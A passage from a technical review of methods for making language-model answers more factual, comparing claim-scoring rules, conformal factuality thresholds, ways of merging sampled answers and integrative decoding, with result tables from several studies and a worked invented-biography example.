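| PopQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| PopQA | GPT-4 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.800 |
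| PopQA | Llama 3 70B | 0.735 | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.784 |

Closeness had the higher AUROC in every row. The gain was larger in the area under the precision-recall curve for false claims, which is higher when the lowest-scoring claims are false. For GPT-3.5 on FActScore with five samples, this area rose from 0.726 to 0.848.

Jiang and colleagues' test gives only weak evidence for their claim that all these gains are statistically significant. They resampled the data many times and applied a significance test to the results as if each were a new observation. With enough resampling, almost any difference passes such a test. The consistency of the gains across twelve comparisons is more convincing.

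Bouchard and colleagues ran a larger comparison and found almost no difference. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on 500 biographies and on 400 new questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. GPT-4o regraded a sample of the claims and agreed with the original grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 89% to 92% of them, whichever model had written them.

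| Questions | Model | Support | Best graph score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Biographies | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 |
| Biographies | GPT-4o-mini | 0.774 | 0.783 |
| Biographies | GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| Biographies | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 |
| Science and geography | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.671 | 0.673 |
| Science and geography | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.669 | 0.670 |
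| Science and geography | GPT-4o-mini | 0.718 | 0.716 |
| Science and geography | GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Science and geography | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.672 | 0.664 |

The two columns never differ by more than 0.009. The graph column slightly overstates how well graph scoring performs, because it shows the best of five graph scores, chosen after the fact. Bouchard and colleagues recommend plain support as the default, since the graph requires splitting and merging every sample.

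The subject matter made more difference than the choice between these scores. Support worked better on biographies than on science and geography for all five models. Jiang and colleagues also got weaker results on Natural Questions than on biographies, and Fan and colleagues got weaker results on LongFact. This may be because errors in biographies often concern dates, places and employers, which a model can invent in many ways, so the errors differ from sample to sample.

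### Why the studies disagree about closeness

Bouchard and colleagues note only that the earlier work used different models and datasets. The published figures are consistent with some more specific explanations, but these are inferences that neither team tested.

One explanation is that claims often tie on support. With five samples and yes or no judgements, a claim in the pool can have only five different support scores. AUROC counts a tie between a true and a false claim as half a success. If only D is false in the Lorne example, support ranks A and B above it and ties C with it, for an AUROC of 2.5/3, or 0.83. Closeness ranks all three true claims above D and gets 1. If C were the false claim instead, closeness would get 0.67, so breaking ties helps only if it tends to rank the true claim higher. Averaged probabilities rarely tie, so closeness would have less room to improve the ranking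 in Bouchard and colleagues' tests.

One way to check this is to change the number of samples. Doubling it allows twice as many different support scores, so it should help counted support more than averaged probabilities. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, going from five samples to ten improved counted support by 0.017 to 0.031, and closeness's lead shrank in all six pairs. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests with averaged probabilities, samples beyond the fifth typically added less than 0.01. Adding stated confidence to support, which is partly a way to break ties, closed between 20% and 70% of the gap to closeness with five samples. This also fits, but it is weaker evidence because stated confidence brings in new information too.

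Ties can't be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues also counted yes or no judgements over five samples and found almost no advantage for closeness. Over six models, closeness averaged 0.841 on biographies, compared with 0.833 for support, and 0.714 on LongFact, compared with 0.723. In Jiang and colleagues' own results on Natural Questions, the AUROCs of the two scores differed by at most 0.011, although closeness still did better on the measure that focuses on false claims.

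The choice of claims may explain some of this. Jiang and colleagues scored merged pools, where each distinct claim counts once. Fan and colleagues seem to have scored each answer's claims without merging them, so a claim that all five answers make counts five times. In the Lorne example, C and D make up half of the merged pool but only two of the nine claims in an unmerged list. Closeness has its advantage among weakly supported claims like these. It can't separate two fully supported claims about the same person, since both are one step from every sample and two steps from every other claim. Bouchard and colleagues scored only the claims in one original answer, which would also leave out many claims that appear in a single sample.

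The two teams also scale closeness differently. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the score of a fully supported claim depends on the size of the pool: with five samples, it is 0.61 in a pool of 10 claims and 0.53 in a pool of 40. Bouchard and colleagues divide by the highest possible value, so a fully supported claim always scores 1. This doesn't affect the ranking within one biography, but the AUROC compares claims from all biographies together. Pools grow when samples disagree, so the unadjusted version may give lower scores to all claims about people the model knows little about. If so, part of its advantage comes from recognising difficult subjects, not from recognising false claims about a given subject. (Pools also grow when answers are longer, which would blur the effect.)

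Scoring the same claims with counts, averages, and both versions of closeness could show which method works best. Until then, averaged entailment probabilities look like the safer choice where a classifier is available. Closeness may be worth the extra work when judgements are yes or no and samples are few, especially for biographies.

### Why a score of 0.8 does not mean 80%

AUROC measures whether true claims rank above false ones, but not whether a claim's score matches the probability that it is true. Bouchard and colleagues tested this with the expected calibration error. They grouped claims with similar scores, compared each group's average score with the share of its claims that were true, and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If a group's scores average 0.6 and 75% of its claims are true, its error is 0.15.

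For support, the error was 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science and geography, so among claims with a support score of 0.8, the share that are true can easily be 65% or 95%. Closeness had errors of 0.09 to 0.21. PageRank had errors of about 0.6 to 0.8, but it isn't meant to be a probability. Its values add up to 1 over all nodes in the graph, so with 85 nodes the average is close to 0.01, even if most of the claims are true.

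Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. For GPT-4o's biographies, stated confidence had a smaller calibration error than support (0.09 compared with 0.15) but a much lower AUROC (0.61 compared with 0.72). A score that gave every claim the same value, equal to the model's overall accuracy, would have no calibration error but be useless for filtering.

Averaging the claim scores gives a score for the whole answer, but how well this score tracks accuracy depends even more on the subject. On biographies, the correlation between average support and the share of true claims was between 0.56 and 0.73, depending on the model. On science and geography, it was between 0.09 and 0.50. Llama 4 Maverick had the 0.09, so its average support barely helped identify the more accurate answers on those subjects, although support still ranked individual claims better than chance.

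## Choosing which claims to keep

Someone has to choose a threshold score, and the system drops every claim below it. A higher threshold usually raises precision but makes the output less informative. Avoiding this trade-off would require a score that ranks every true claim above every false one, and no score tested so far does that.

When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, the filter therefore removed about 23 of the 28 false ones and about 27 of the 72 true ones.

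### Setting the threshold by hand or by tuning

The simplest option is to pick a threshold that seems reasonable, such as one half. Support scores based on yes or no judgements often tie, so five answers allow only five different filters, and moving from one to the next can remove a large share of the claims. Jiang and colleagues argue that closeness centrality has an advantage here because it takes more distinct values, which allows finer adjustments.

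Thirukovalluru and colleagues tuned the threshold for QAMPARI and for QUEST, a set of list questions built from Wikipedia categories ("Name some Mary Stewart novels"), using questions set aside as a development set. They chose the value that best balanced precision and recall, counting five correct items as full recall. On QAMPARI, raising the threshold made the lists shorter and more precise but reduced recall.

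For their two sets of questions with prose answers, they instead set the threshold so that the selected sentences fitted comfortably into the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. That threshold depends on the model's capacity and is only a weak indication of how reliable the sentences are.

Tuning gives good average results on questions like those in the development set, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often an answer will be free of errors.

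### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose the threshold so that a given share of answers contain no false claims at all. If α is the error rate that the user will tolerate, the goal is

$$P(\text{every kept claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Requiring every claim in an answer to be true is much more demanding than requiring high precision. If an answer has 25 claims and each has an independent 98% chance of being true, the whole answer has only about a 60% chance of being correct.

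The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect n prompts like those the system will receive. Generate an answer to each, split it into claims, score the claims and label them true or false. These are the calibration prompts.
2. For each calibration prompt, find the lowest safe threshold, meaning the lowest one at which every kept claim is true.
3. Sort these n values from smallest to largest and take number k, where

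$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

4. Use that value as the threshold for all new prompts.

The lowest safe threshold is just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim. In the Edda Lorne example, if only the medal (support score 0.25) is false, the threshold is just above 0.25, which also removes the true place of death because it has the same score. If the university (0.75) is false, the threshold is just above 0.75, and only the birthplace remains. If all four claims are true, no claims need removing and the threshold is 0.

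With 19 calibration prompts and α = 0.1, k is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the three largest of the 19 values are 0.71, 0.83 and 0.96, the threshold is the 18th smallest, 0.83. It is high enough for every calibration prompt except the one whose value is 0.96.

The proof assumes that the new prompt and the calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 is equally likely. This holds if someone draws them all at random from the same source. The new prompt has a lowest safe threshold too, although nobody knows what it is. Ignoring ties, this value is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 values. If it ranks 18th or lower, it does not exceed the 18th smallest calibration value, so the chosen threshold is high enough and every kept claim is true. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%. In general,

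$$P(r_{\text{new}} \le r_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where r with subscript "new" is the new prompt's lowest safe threshold and r with subscript (k) is the kth smallest calibration value.

The formula uses n + 1 because the new prompt is part of the ranking. With ten calibration prompts and a 90% target, it selects the tenth smallest value, since the ninth would give only 9/11, or 82%. A small calibration set also limits how strict the target can be. With 19 prompts the target can be at most 95%, and a 99% target needs at least 99 prompts.

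Conformal factuality takes its name from conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. An image classifier might return "cat or dog" instead of "cat". Free text has too many possible answers to list, so Mohri and Hashimoto let a text represent all the statements that entail it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" represents a set that includes the more specific truth that he was born at Sinking Spring Farm, near Hodgenville, Kentucky. Removing claims from a text enlarges this set, because more statements entail a less specific text, just as adding "or dog" enlarges the classifier's set.

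The proof gives the same guarantee for any scores, even random ones. But with random scores, false claims would often score near the top, and the threshold would have to be so high that few true claims survived. Better scores therefore let the method keep more text at the same level of reliability.

### How well it worked

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts each from FActScore, Natural Questions and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves, after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective claims as true and unverifiable claims as false. Their main score for a claim was how many of five extra samples contained it, and they used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties.

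To check the guarantee, they split each set in half at random 1,000 times, fitted the threshold on one half and measured the share of fully correct answers on the other. The average share was very close to the target. Its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points, which is unsurprising with only 25 prompts in each half.

The cost in lost claims depended heavily on the task:

| Prompts | Fully correct before filtering | Fully correct after filtering | Claims removed |
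|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| MATH | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

On FActScore, the filter removed about half of the claims from most biographies, so it did not reach its target simply by deleting the hardest answers. For example, it removed the date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, but kept the account of his career.

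The researchers also tried a looser goal, in which at least 70% of a biography's kept claims had to be true. The filter then removed fewer claims, but the researchers considered the gain small. Another variant ranks the claims within each answer and uses the rank as the score. It removes a more similar share of claims from each answer, but more claims overall.

### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over prompts like the calibration prompts. If half of the prompts are about famous people and 98% of their filtered answers are correct, the average can still be 90% with only 82% of the answers about obscure people correct. The guarantee does not apply to individual prompts, so a user who asks about an obscure chemist cannot assume a 90% chance of a correct answer.

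The guaranteed share of correct answers is also an average over possible calibration sets. A developer draws one set and keeps using the same threshold, which may be too low or too high. With 19 prompts and a 90% target, the long-run share of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points from one calibration set to another. With 999 prompts, it is about 1 point.

A change of topic can break the guarantee. A threshold fitted on biographies may be far too low for questions about drug doses, because the new prompts are not exchangeable with the calibration prompts. Replacing the model, the splitter or the scoring method can also break it, because the old calibration values come from a different system.

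"True" means only that the labeller would call the claim true. If a language model labels some false claims as true, the threshold will be too low, and the test results won't show this if the same model does the grading.

The guarantee applies to the list of kept claims. It extends to the finished text only if the model that writes the text neither adds nor removes a claim, which Mohri and Hashimoto assume. They suggest showing the claims next to the text so that users can compare the two.

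Finally, an empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claims. Suppose the filter removes every claim from 60 of 100 answers, and 10 of the remaining 40 contain a false claim. The system has met its 90% target, but a quarter of its non-empty answers are wrong.

### Percentiles of claim scores

Jiang and colleagues set their threshold at a percentile of the claim scores in a small training set. As described, this does not guarantee correctness at a level determined by the percentile, although they write that it does and cite Mohri and Hashimoto for the guarantee.

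If half of the training claims score below 0.6, a threshold of 0.6 will drop about half of the claims from similar prompts. The threshold is calculated only from the scores, so it would stay the same if someone changed every label in the training set from true to false. Choosing a percentile of the training scores therefore controls how much text the filter removes, and any effect on accuracy has to be measured separately.

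Adding labels isn't enough if the percentile is taken over individual claims. If the threshold were the 90th percentile of false claims' scores, about 90% of false claims would fall below it. But in an answer with five false claims, it would remove all five only 59% of the time, if the claims were independent. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this by taking the percentile over one value per prompt, set by its highest-scoring false claim. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) restates their method the same way.

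The correct version could still work with uncertainty-aware decoding. Mohri and Hashimoto filter the claims in one answer, but their proof also holds for a merged pool, as long as the calibration prompts go through the same sampling, merging and scoring as new ones. Labelling need not be much more work, because a labeller can start with the highest-scoring claim and stop at the first false one. The claims scored below it don't affect the calibration value.

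If each claim's score stays the same, adding claims from other samples can raise the highest score among false claims but cannot lower it. The threshold may therefore have to be higher than for a single answer, which would offset some of the information gained from merging.

### Different thresholds for different prompts

One response to the problem of averages is to let the threshold depend on the prompt. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) does this with quantile regression, which predicts a value that a chosen share of cases fall below, rather than an average as in ordinary regression. For a 90% target, the regression penalizes a threshold that is too low for a calibration prompt nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. With an adjustment for the new prompt, this gives the desired error rate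 within every group the developer defined in advance, such as a topic or a range of popularity.

They tested it on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of people drawn from a set of 8,516 names. The scores were too weak to guarantee error-free biographies without removing most of the text, so they allowed up to three false claims in each. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with the person's Wikipedia page views. The adjusted thresholds came close to the target error rate at every level of popularity, keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

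Groups can also overlap, since one person may be a woman, a politician and French. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) formed 77 overlapping groups from personal attributes and tested two small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on 8,541 people. A single threshold met the target over the whole dataset but missed it within groups by up to 10 percentage points on average.

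One of their remedies starts with that single threshold and finds the group with the largest error, weighted by the group's size. It then refits the threshold on that group's calibration prompts and moves to the next group. The other adds group membership to a quantile regression. Both remedies reduced the errors within groups for both models and all three scores tested, but neither eliminated them.

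The same study shows how labelled data can turn a support score into a usable probability. Llama 2's raw support scores differed from the true rates by a root-mean-square error of about 57 percentage points. Rescaling them with logistic regression reduced this to about 1.5 points overall, but left an error of about 24 points in the worst group. Including the groups in the regression reduced the worst-group error to about 8 points. A score that looks well calibrated on the whole dataset can therefore still mislead users who ask about one kind of person.

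### Keeping more text

Cherian and colleagues also tackled the loss of true claims, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. At a 90% target, a filter based on how often claims recurred kept only 24% of claims on average. They then combined four scores: recurrence across samples, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and a token probability from the model's own evaluation. Weighting these scores to keep as many claims as possible raised the share to 39%, but the filter still removed most of the answer.

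The other approach fixes the amount of text and lets the probability vary. The system aims to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer and reports the chance that all the kept claims are true. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Requiring a 90% chance that all the kept claims were true removed nearly everything, while requiring a 63% chance kept nearly the whole answer.

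Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the share of answers that were fully correct. These probabilities are informative, but they don't make the text more accurate. A medical answer with a 63% guarantee has roughly a one in three chance of containing a false claim, and the user can't tell which claim might be false.

The medical labels may also be unreliable, because GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Many of the reference answers were themselves written by a language model. The probabilities may therefore be better calibrated to GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments than to the medical facts.

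### Claims that depend on each other

A filter can also keep a true claim but remove the one that gives it meaning. In mathematics, this sometimes does little harm. In an example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4 was asked to sum three powers of i, the square root of −1. It evaluated one power incorrectly and so got the wrong total. The filter removed the faulty step and the total, leaving two correct terms and an unfinished third for the reader to complete.

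*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) gives an example of a less useful result. A model has to find two unknown coordinates of points on a line. It calculates the slope in two ways and then writes "Setting these equal gives", followed by an equation. A filter that judges each step separately can remove the two slopes but keep this sentence. The equation is correct, but the reader can't tell where it came from or what "these" refers to.

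Coherent factuality requires each kept step to be correct and supported by the steps kept before it. The filter therefore has to treat an unsupported step as an error, or remove it together with the step it depended on.

Biographies have fewer such dependencies, and making each claim self-contained removes some of them, but the claims then repeat facts from one another. If the filter keeps "Lorne resigned from the Basel post in 1936" but removes "Lorne held a post in Basel", the answer still implies the removed claim. If the post never existed, conformal calibration would count the remaining claim as false, but the filter itself doesn't detect the inconsistency.

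### How much survives under strict targets

Studies from 2026 have applied conformal filtering to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before answering, and they choose the threshold in the same way. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) evaluates filters by coverage, the share of answers with no false claims left, and retention, the average share of claims that remain. The two figures are meaningful only together, since an empty answer has full coverage and no retention.

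*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on three datasets of questions that require facts from several documents. The ranges below cover all six combinations of model and dataset.

| Measure | No filter | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported answers | 56–76% | 89–91% | 96–97% |
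| Claims kept | 100% | 20–60% | 4–31% |
| Answers with any claims left | not reported | 32–78% | 10–51% |

The filter came close to the 90% target and exceeded the 95% one, but at the stricter level it removed every claim from about 50% to 90% of the answers. It kept the smallest share of claims from GPT-4o-mini, about 5% on HotpotQA and 4% on Natural Questions.

The remaining answers may be less reliable than the target suggests. If the study counts empty answers as fully supported, as conformal factuality does, then 3% to 4% of all answers still contained an unsupported claim at the 95% target. In the combination where only 10% of answers had any claims left, roughly 30% to 40% of those answers would then contain an unsupported claim. Without a filter, the rate was between 24% and 44%, so most of the apparent improvement in that combination would come from empty answers.

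*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) measured non-empty answers separately in systems that decide what to look up, and found that stricter targets left fewer of these answers but a larger share of them were fully supported. The outcome depends on whether the scores can identify answers without errors. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also describes score quality as critical to the filter's effectiveness. Anyone choosing a threshold should therefore check three figures on labelled prompts: the share of answers with any content, the share of claims kept, and the share of non-empty answers that are fully correct.

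## Turning the samples into one answer

In uncertainty-aware decoding, a language model writes the answer from the claims that pass the filter. A system can instead return the best complete sample, delete the weak claims from one answer, or combine the samples token by token without listing any claims.

### Selecting a whole sample

Claim scores can help choose a whole sample. Wang and colleagues average the endorsement scores of the facts in each sample and return the sample with the highest average. Thirukovalluru and colleagues use 50 samples per question, too many to compare reliably in one prompt, so they group similar sentences and score each sample by the total size of the groups it contributes to.

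These rules can choose different samples. In the Edda Lorne example, all four samples support the birthplace (A) and three support the university (B), while the medal (C) and the place of death (D) have one supporting sample each.

| Sample | Claims | Average endorsement | Sum of group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.56 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | A, B | 0.83 | 7 |
| 4 | A, D | 0.50 | 5 |

Choosing by average score selects sample 2 or 3, which contain only well-supported claims. Choosing by total score selects sample 1, including the doubtful medal. The total favours long samples because every extra claim adds at least 1, while the average favours short ones, since a sample that gave only the birthplace would score a perfect 1.

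Selection returns the text exactly as the model wrote it, so no later step can distort it. But it can't combine facts from different samples. Thirukovalluru and colleagues estimated the effect of this limitation on ASQA, where the score is the share of reference answers that appear in the text. A selector that knew the reference answers and always chose the best of 50 samples would do only about as well as their merging method. The merged answers contained 44.1% of the reference answers, while 56.1% appeared in at least one sample, so better merging could recover more. These figures don't measure how many false claims came with the true ones.

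### Deleting weak claims from one answer

Deletion works on a single answer, usually the greedy one, and tends to preserve that answer's order and emphasis.

Jiang and colleagues compared this approach with pooling, using the same support score and writing prompt for both. Pooling gave a better trade-off when the answer was meant to contain many claims, but using claims from the greedy answer alone reached a higher peak precision. This fits the earlier point that every added sample brings new false claims, some of which may score well. Pooling may therefore be the worse choice for someone who wants only a few very safe statements.

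Even deleting a claim usually involves rewriting. Removing the medal from "Edda Lorne was born in Graz and won the Harcourt Medal" leaves a sentence that needs repair. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, a language model wrote a new paragraph from the remaining claims, even when they all came from one answer. The writing errors discussed below can therefore occur with a single answer too, although its claims are less likely to conflict.

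### Writing from the pool

The three methods that write from pooled material give the writer different inputs and different amounts of freedom.

| Method | What the writer receives | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | The topic and the kept claims | A coherent paragraph that uses all the facts where possible, without filler |
| Wang and colleagues | The question and the kept facts, after removal of duplicates | An answer to the question, "given the materials above" |
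| Thirukovalluru and colleagues | The question, the longest sentence from each large group, and two worked examples | A single answer that combines the relevant sentences and adds "any missing details" |

None of these methods passes the support scores to the writer, so the writer cannot distinguish a claim that barely passed the threshold from one that every sample supports.

Jiang and colleagues set the tightest limits. They tell the model not to misrepresent or overlook any fact, and to let the number of facts determine the paragraph's length. They don't explicitly forbid new facts, but they discourage them by telling the model to avoid filler.

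Wang and colleagues introduce the facts as "Knowledge from other sources", although they come from the same model that writes the answer. They then repeat the original question. If the question asks for a biography and only six facts remain, nothing in the prompt stops the model from filling out the biography from memory.

The prompt used by Thirukovalluru and colleagues encourages such additions, and its worked examples include them. In one example, the question is where Bruno lived in *The Boy in the Striped Pajamas*. The input sentences mention Berlin, Germany, Auschwitz and his father's promotion. The model answer adds his father's name, the Second World War and Auschwitz's location in occupied Poland. In another example, about the television character Nathan, the answer names an actor, Nathan Purdee, who appears in none of the input sentences.

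Additions like these can be correct and helpful, but they bypass the support check. They also make the ASQA results harder to interpret, because an answer gains credit for every reference answer it contains, whether it came from the samples or the model added it while writing the final answer. This may be another reason randomly chosen groups did nearly as well there as the largest groups. The list questions in QAMPARI and QUEST don't have this problem, because the final answer is the list of kept items and no model rewrites it.

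### What the writer can get wrong

A paragraph needs connections that a list of claims doesn't provide. Suppose the kept claims include "Lorne studied at the University of Zurich" and "Lorne taught in Basel". A writer may turn them into "After graduating from Zurich, Lorne moved to Basel to teach". This adds three claims that the support scores don't cover: that she graduated, that Zurich came before Basel, and that she moved for the job.

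Two separate claims can also merge into a false one. If the samples agree that Lorne won a prize and that she published her main work in 1934, the text may give 1934 as the year of the prize. The risk is greater with common names. If half the samples describe a chemist called John Smith and the other half describe a painter with the same name, a threshold of one half keeps the main claims about both, and the writer may combine them into one person who was both a chemist and a painter. Selecting one whole sample would avoid this, because each sample describes only one person.

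Contradictions are hard to resolve at this stage. If a low threshold keeps both 1901 and 1910 as Lorne's birth year, the model writing the answer receives both. Jiang and colleagues' prompt covers redundant facts but not conflicting ones, and the model can't sensibly follow the general instruction to use all the facts. The model also doesn't receive the scores, which would show which year has more support. It may pick the wrong year, state both, or attach 1910 to some other event in her life. Passing the scores to the model would be an easy improvement.

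The rule for redundant facts, which tells the model to keep "the most comprehensive one", also systematically selects the less certain version. As long as the entailment judgments are consistent, a specific claim can never have more support than the general claims it entails. For example, if all four samples give Lorne's birth year and two also give 4 March, a threshold of one half keeps both versions, and the rule then selects the full date.

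The answers lose their order and emphasis earlier, when they become a list. Merging adds new claims at the end of the list, so a fact about Lorne's childhood may come after her death. The writer has to restore the order, and for undated claims it can only guess. Each claim also takes up one line, whether the original answers gave it a paragraph or half a sentence. Support can't replace the lost emphasis, because it measures how often a claim recurs rather than how much it matters. A system could give the writer the greedy answer as an outline, but the writer might then put deleted claims back into the text.

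### Checking the rewritten text

Jiang and colleagues use FActScore to grade the finished paragraphs, not the list of kept claims. Their precision figures therefore combine false claims that passed the filter with errors added during writing, so readers can't tell how much the writing step lowers precision.

One result from Wang and colleagues suggests that writers do add material. As they raised the threshold for the larger Llama 2 model, the precision of the biographies rose and then fell. The strictest setting kept only facts supported by every other sample, which left the writer with an average of 11.3 facts. Wang and colleagues think the new answer suffered because the facts were too few and not varied enough. But if the writer had only restated them, stricter filtering should normally have raised precision. The fall makes more sense if the model fills the gaps with unchecked claims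 from memory.

Cheng provides more direct evidence from six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each asked for five major achievements of a computer scientist. GPT-4-Turbo compared each achievement in the final answer with the eight samples the answer came from, giving 1 if a sample supported the achievement, 0 if it contradicted it and 0.5 if it did neither. Depending on the model, randomly drawn answers averaged between 0.60 and 0.71, and answers rewritten with self-endorsement averaged between 0.63 and 0.75.

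That improvement is surprisingly small. The study set the self-endorsement threshold at 0.8, so the averages should have been above 0.8 if the final answers had contained only facts that passed. The request for five achievements may have led the model to invent some when too few facts survived. Alternatively, the small models judged endorsement themselves and may have accepted facts that GPT-4-Turbo would have rejected. Each achievement can also contain several facts, and a sample may support only some of them.

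A direct test would compare the final text with the kept list. Any claim in the text that the list doesn't entail is an addition, and any claim on the list that the text doesn't entail is an omission. The system already has the necessary splitting and entailment prompts, so it could run this test on every answer and generate a new draft if the text fails.

### Merging token by token

Cheng's integrative decoding has no separate writing step. The samples influence the wording of the new answer while the model generates it, as follows.

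1. Draw several answers to the question. Cheng uses a temperature of 0.7 and up to 16 answers.
2. Build one prompt for each sampled answer. It contains the question, that answer, and the question again with an instruction to answer it anew.
3. Run the model on all these prompts at the same time. For each prompt, it computes the probability of every possible next token.
4. For each token, add up the logarithms of its probabilities across the prompts. Choose the token with the highest sum.
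5. Append this token to every copy and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the answer ends.

All copies receive the same tokens, so they all end up with the same answer. If x is the question, r with subscript j is the jth of k sampled answers, and y with subscript <t is the text written so far, the next token is

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(v \mid x, r_j, x, y_{<t})$$

where v ranges over the vocabulary. The method rests on an assumption about in-context learning, the tendency of language models to follow material in the prompt. A model that has just read a sampled answer should give higher probabilities to words that agree with it, even if the wording differs. The sum should then favour text that agrees with many samples and still reads well.

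Suppose one sample says that Edda Lorne studied in Zurich from 1920 to 1924, another says only that she studied in Zurich, and a third says that she studied in Vienna. The new answer so far reads "Lorne studied in". With invented probabilities, and treating each city as one token, the next two steps could look like this:

| Step | Token | Copy with sample 1 | Copy with sample 2 | Copy with sample 3 | Sum of logarithms |
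|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Zurich" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −2.19 |
| 1 | "Vienna" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −4.27 |
| 2 | "from" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −5.12 |
| 2 | full stop | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −1.78 |

"Zurich" wins the first step, so all three copies must continue from it, including the one whose sample contains "Vienna". In the second step, only the first copy ranks "from", which would introduce the dates, highest. The full stop wins, so the answer leaves out the dates, although nothing has identified them as a claim.

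Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a single very low value can rule out a token. Suppose that after "Lorne was born in", three copies give "Graz" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.001, because the third sample names Vienna, while all three give "Austria" 0.2. The products are 0.00036 for "Graz" and 0.008 for "Austria", so integrative decoding chooses "Austria". Averaging the probabilities would choose "Graz", with 0.40 against 0.20. Integrative decoding can therefore produce a vaguer statement that is compatible with every sample, even when most samples agree on something specific.

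The method also has no threshold, so users can't ask for a shorter, safer answer. It needs the probabilities of all candidate tokens, which rules out models that return only text.

### How well integrative decoding worked

Cheng tested the method on 410 questions from TruthfulQA, on the achievements of 128 computer scientists (the Biographies benchmark), and on 120 LongFact prompts that ask for long, detailed descriptions. Recall on LongFact is the number of true claims divided by 128. Each cell shows greedy decoding on the left and integrative decoding on the right.

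| Model | TruthfulQA, true answers (%) | Biographies, correct achievements (%) | LongFact, precision (%) | LongFact, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.7 → 55.9 | 16.2 → 17.3 | 88.1 → 89.0 | 75.6 → 77.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.4 → 63.4 | 26.6 → 42.0 | 90.0 → 92.2 | 70.7 → 77.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.9 → 78.8 | 18.6 → 22.6 | 91.2 → 91.8 | 61.1 → 68.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 56.3 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 35.5 | 90.0 → 91.7 | 57.1 → 64.2 |
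| Gemma 2 9B | 68.1 → 77.1 | 37.2 → 52.4 | 95.7 → 97.1 | 58.3 → 69.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 58.5 → 65.1 | 28.7 → 36.2 | 87.2 → 89.2 | 62.7 → 66.4 |

Every figure improved, but the paper's headline gains of 11.2, 15.4 and 8.5 percentage points are for the best model on each benchmark. The 11.2 combines truth with informativeness on TruthfulQA, and the 8.5 combines precision with recall on LongFact. Averaged over the six models, the same measures rose by about 7, 8 and 5 points. In further tests on Biographies, with models of up to 72 billion parameters and some larger ones, the gains tended to grow with model size.

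On LongFact, most of the improvement is in recall, which rose by 6.4 points on average, compared with 1.5 for precision. Part of the recall gain may come from the prompt, because each copy includes the instruction to answer again "and try to add more details", which the greedy prompt lacks. Running a single copy with the same wording would show how much the instruction contributes. Cheng varied the number of samples on LongFact but reported only precision for that test.

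GPT-4 judged the TruthfulQA answers using reference answers and the achievements using Wikipedia extracts. The LongFact prompt included no reference material, so the LongFact figures depend on the accuracy of GPT-4's own knowledge. Some TruthfulQA verdicts are also hard to understand. When asked why chameleons change colour, Mistral gave communication, camouflage and temperature control as reasons under both methods, but GPT-4 marked the greedy answer wrong and the merged one right.

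Three computer science students graded Llama 3's answers to a subset of 128 TruthfulQA questions. They rated 65.6% of the merged answers true, compared with 64.1% for self-reflection, a method that puts all the samples into one prompt and asks for a corrected answer. The lead over self-reflection is only two questions, but the lead over regenerated self-endorsement, which scored 55.5%, is larger.

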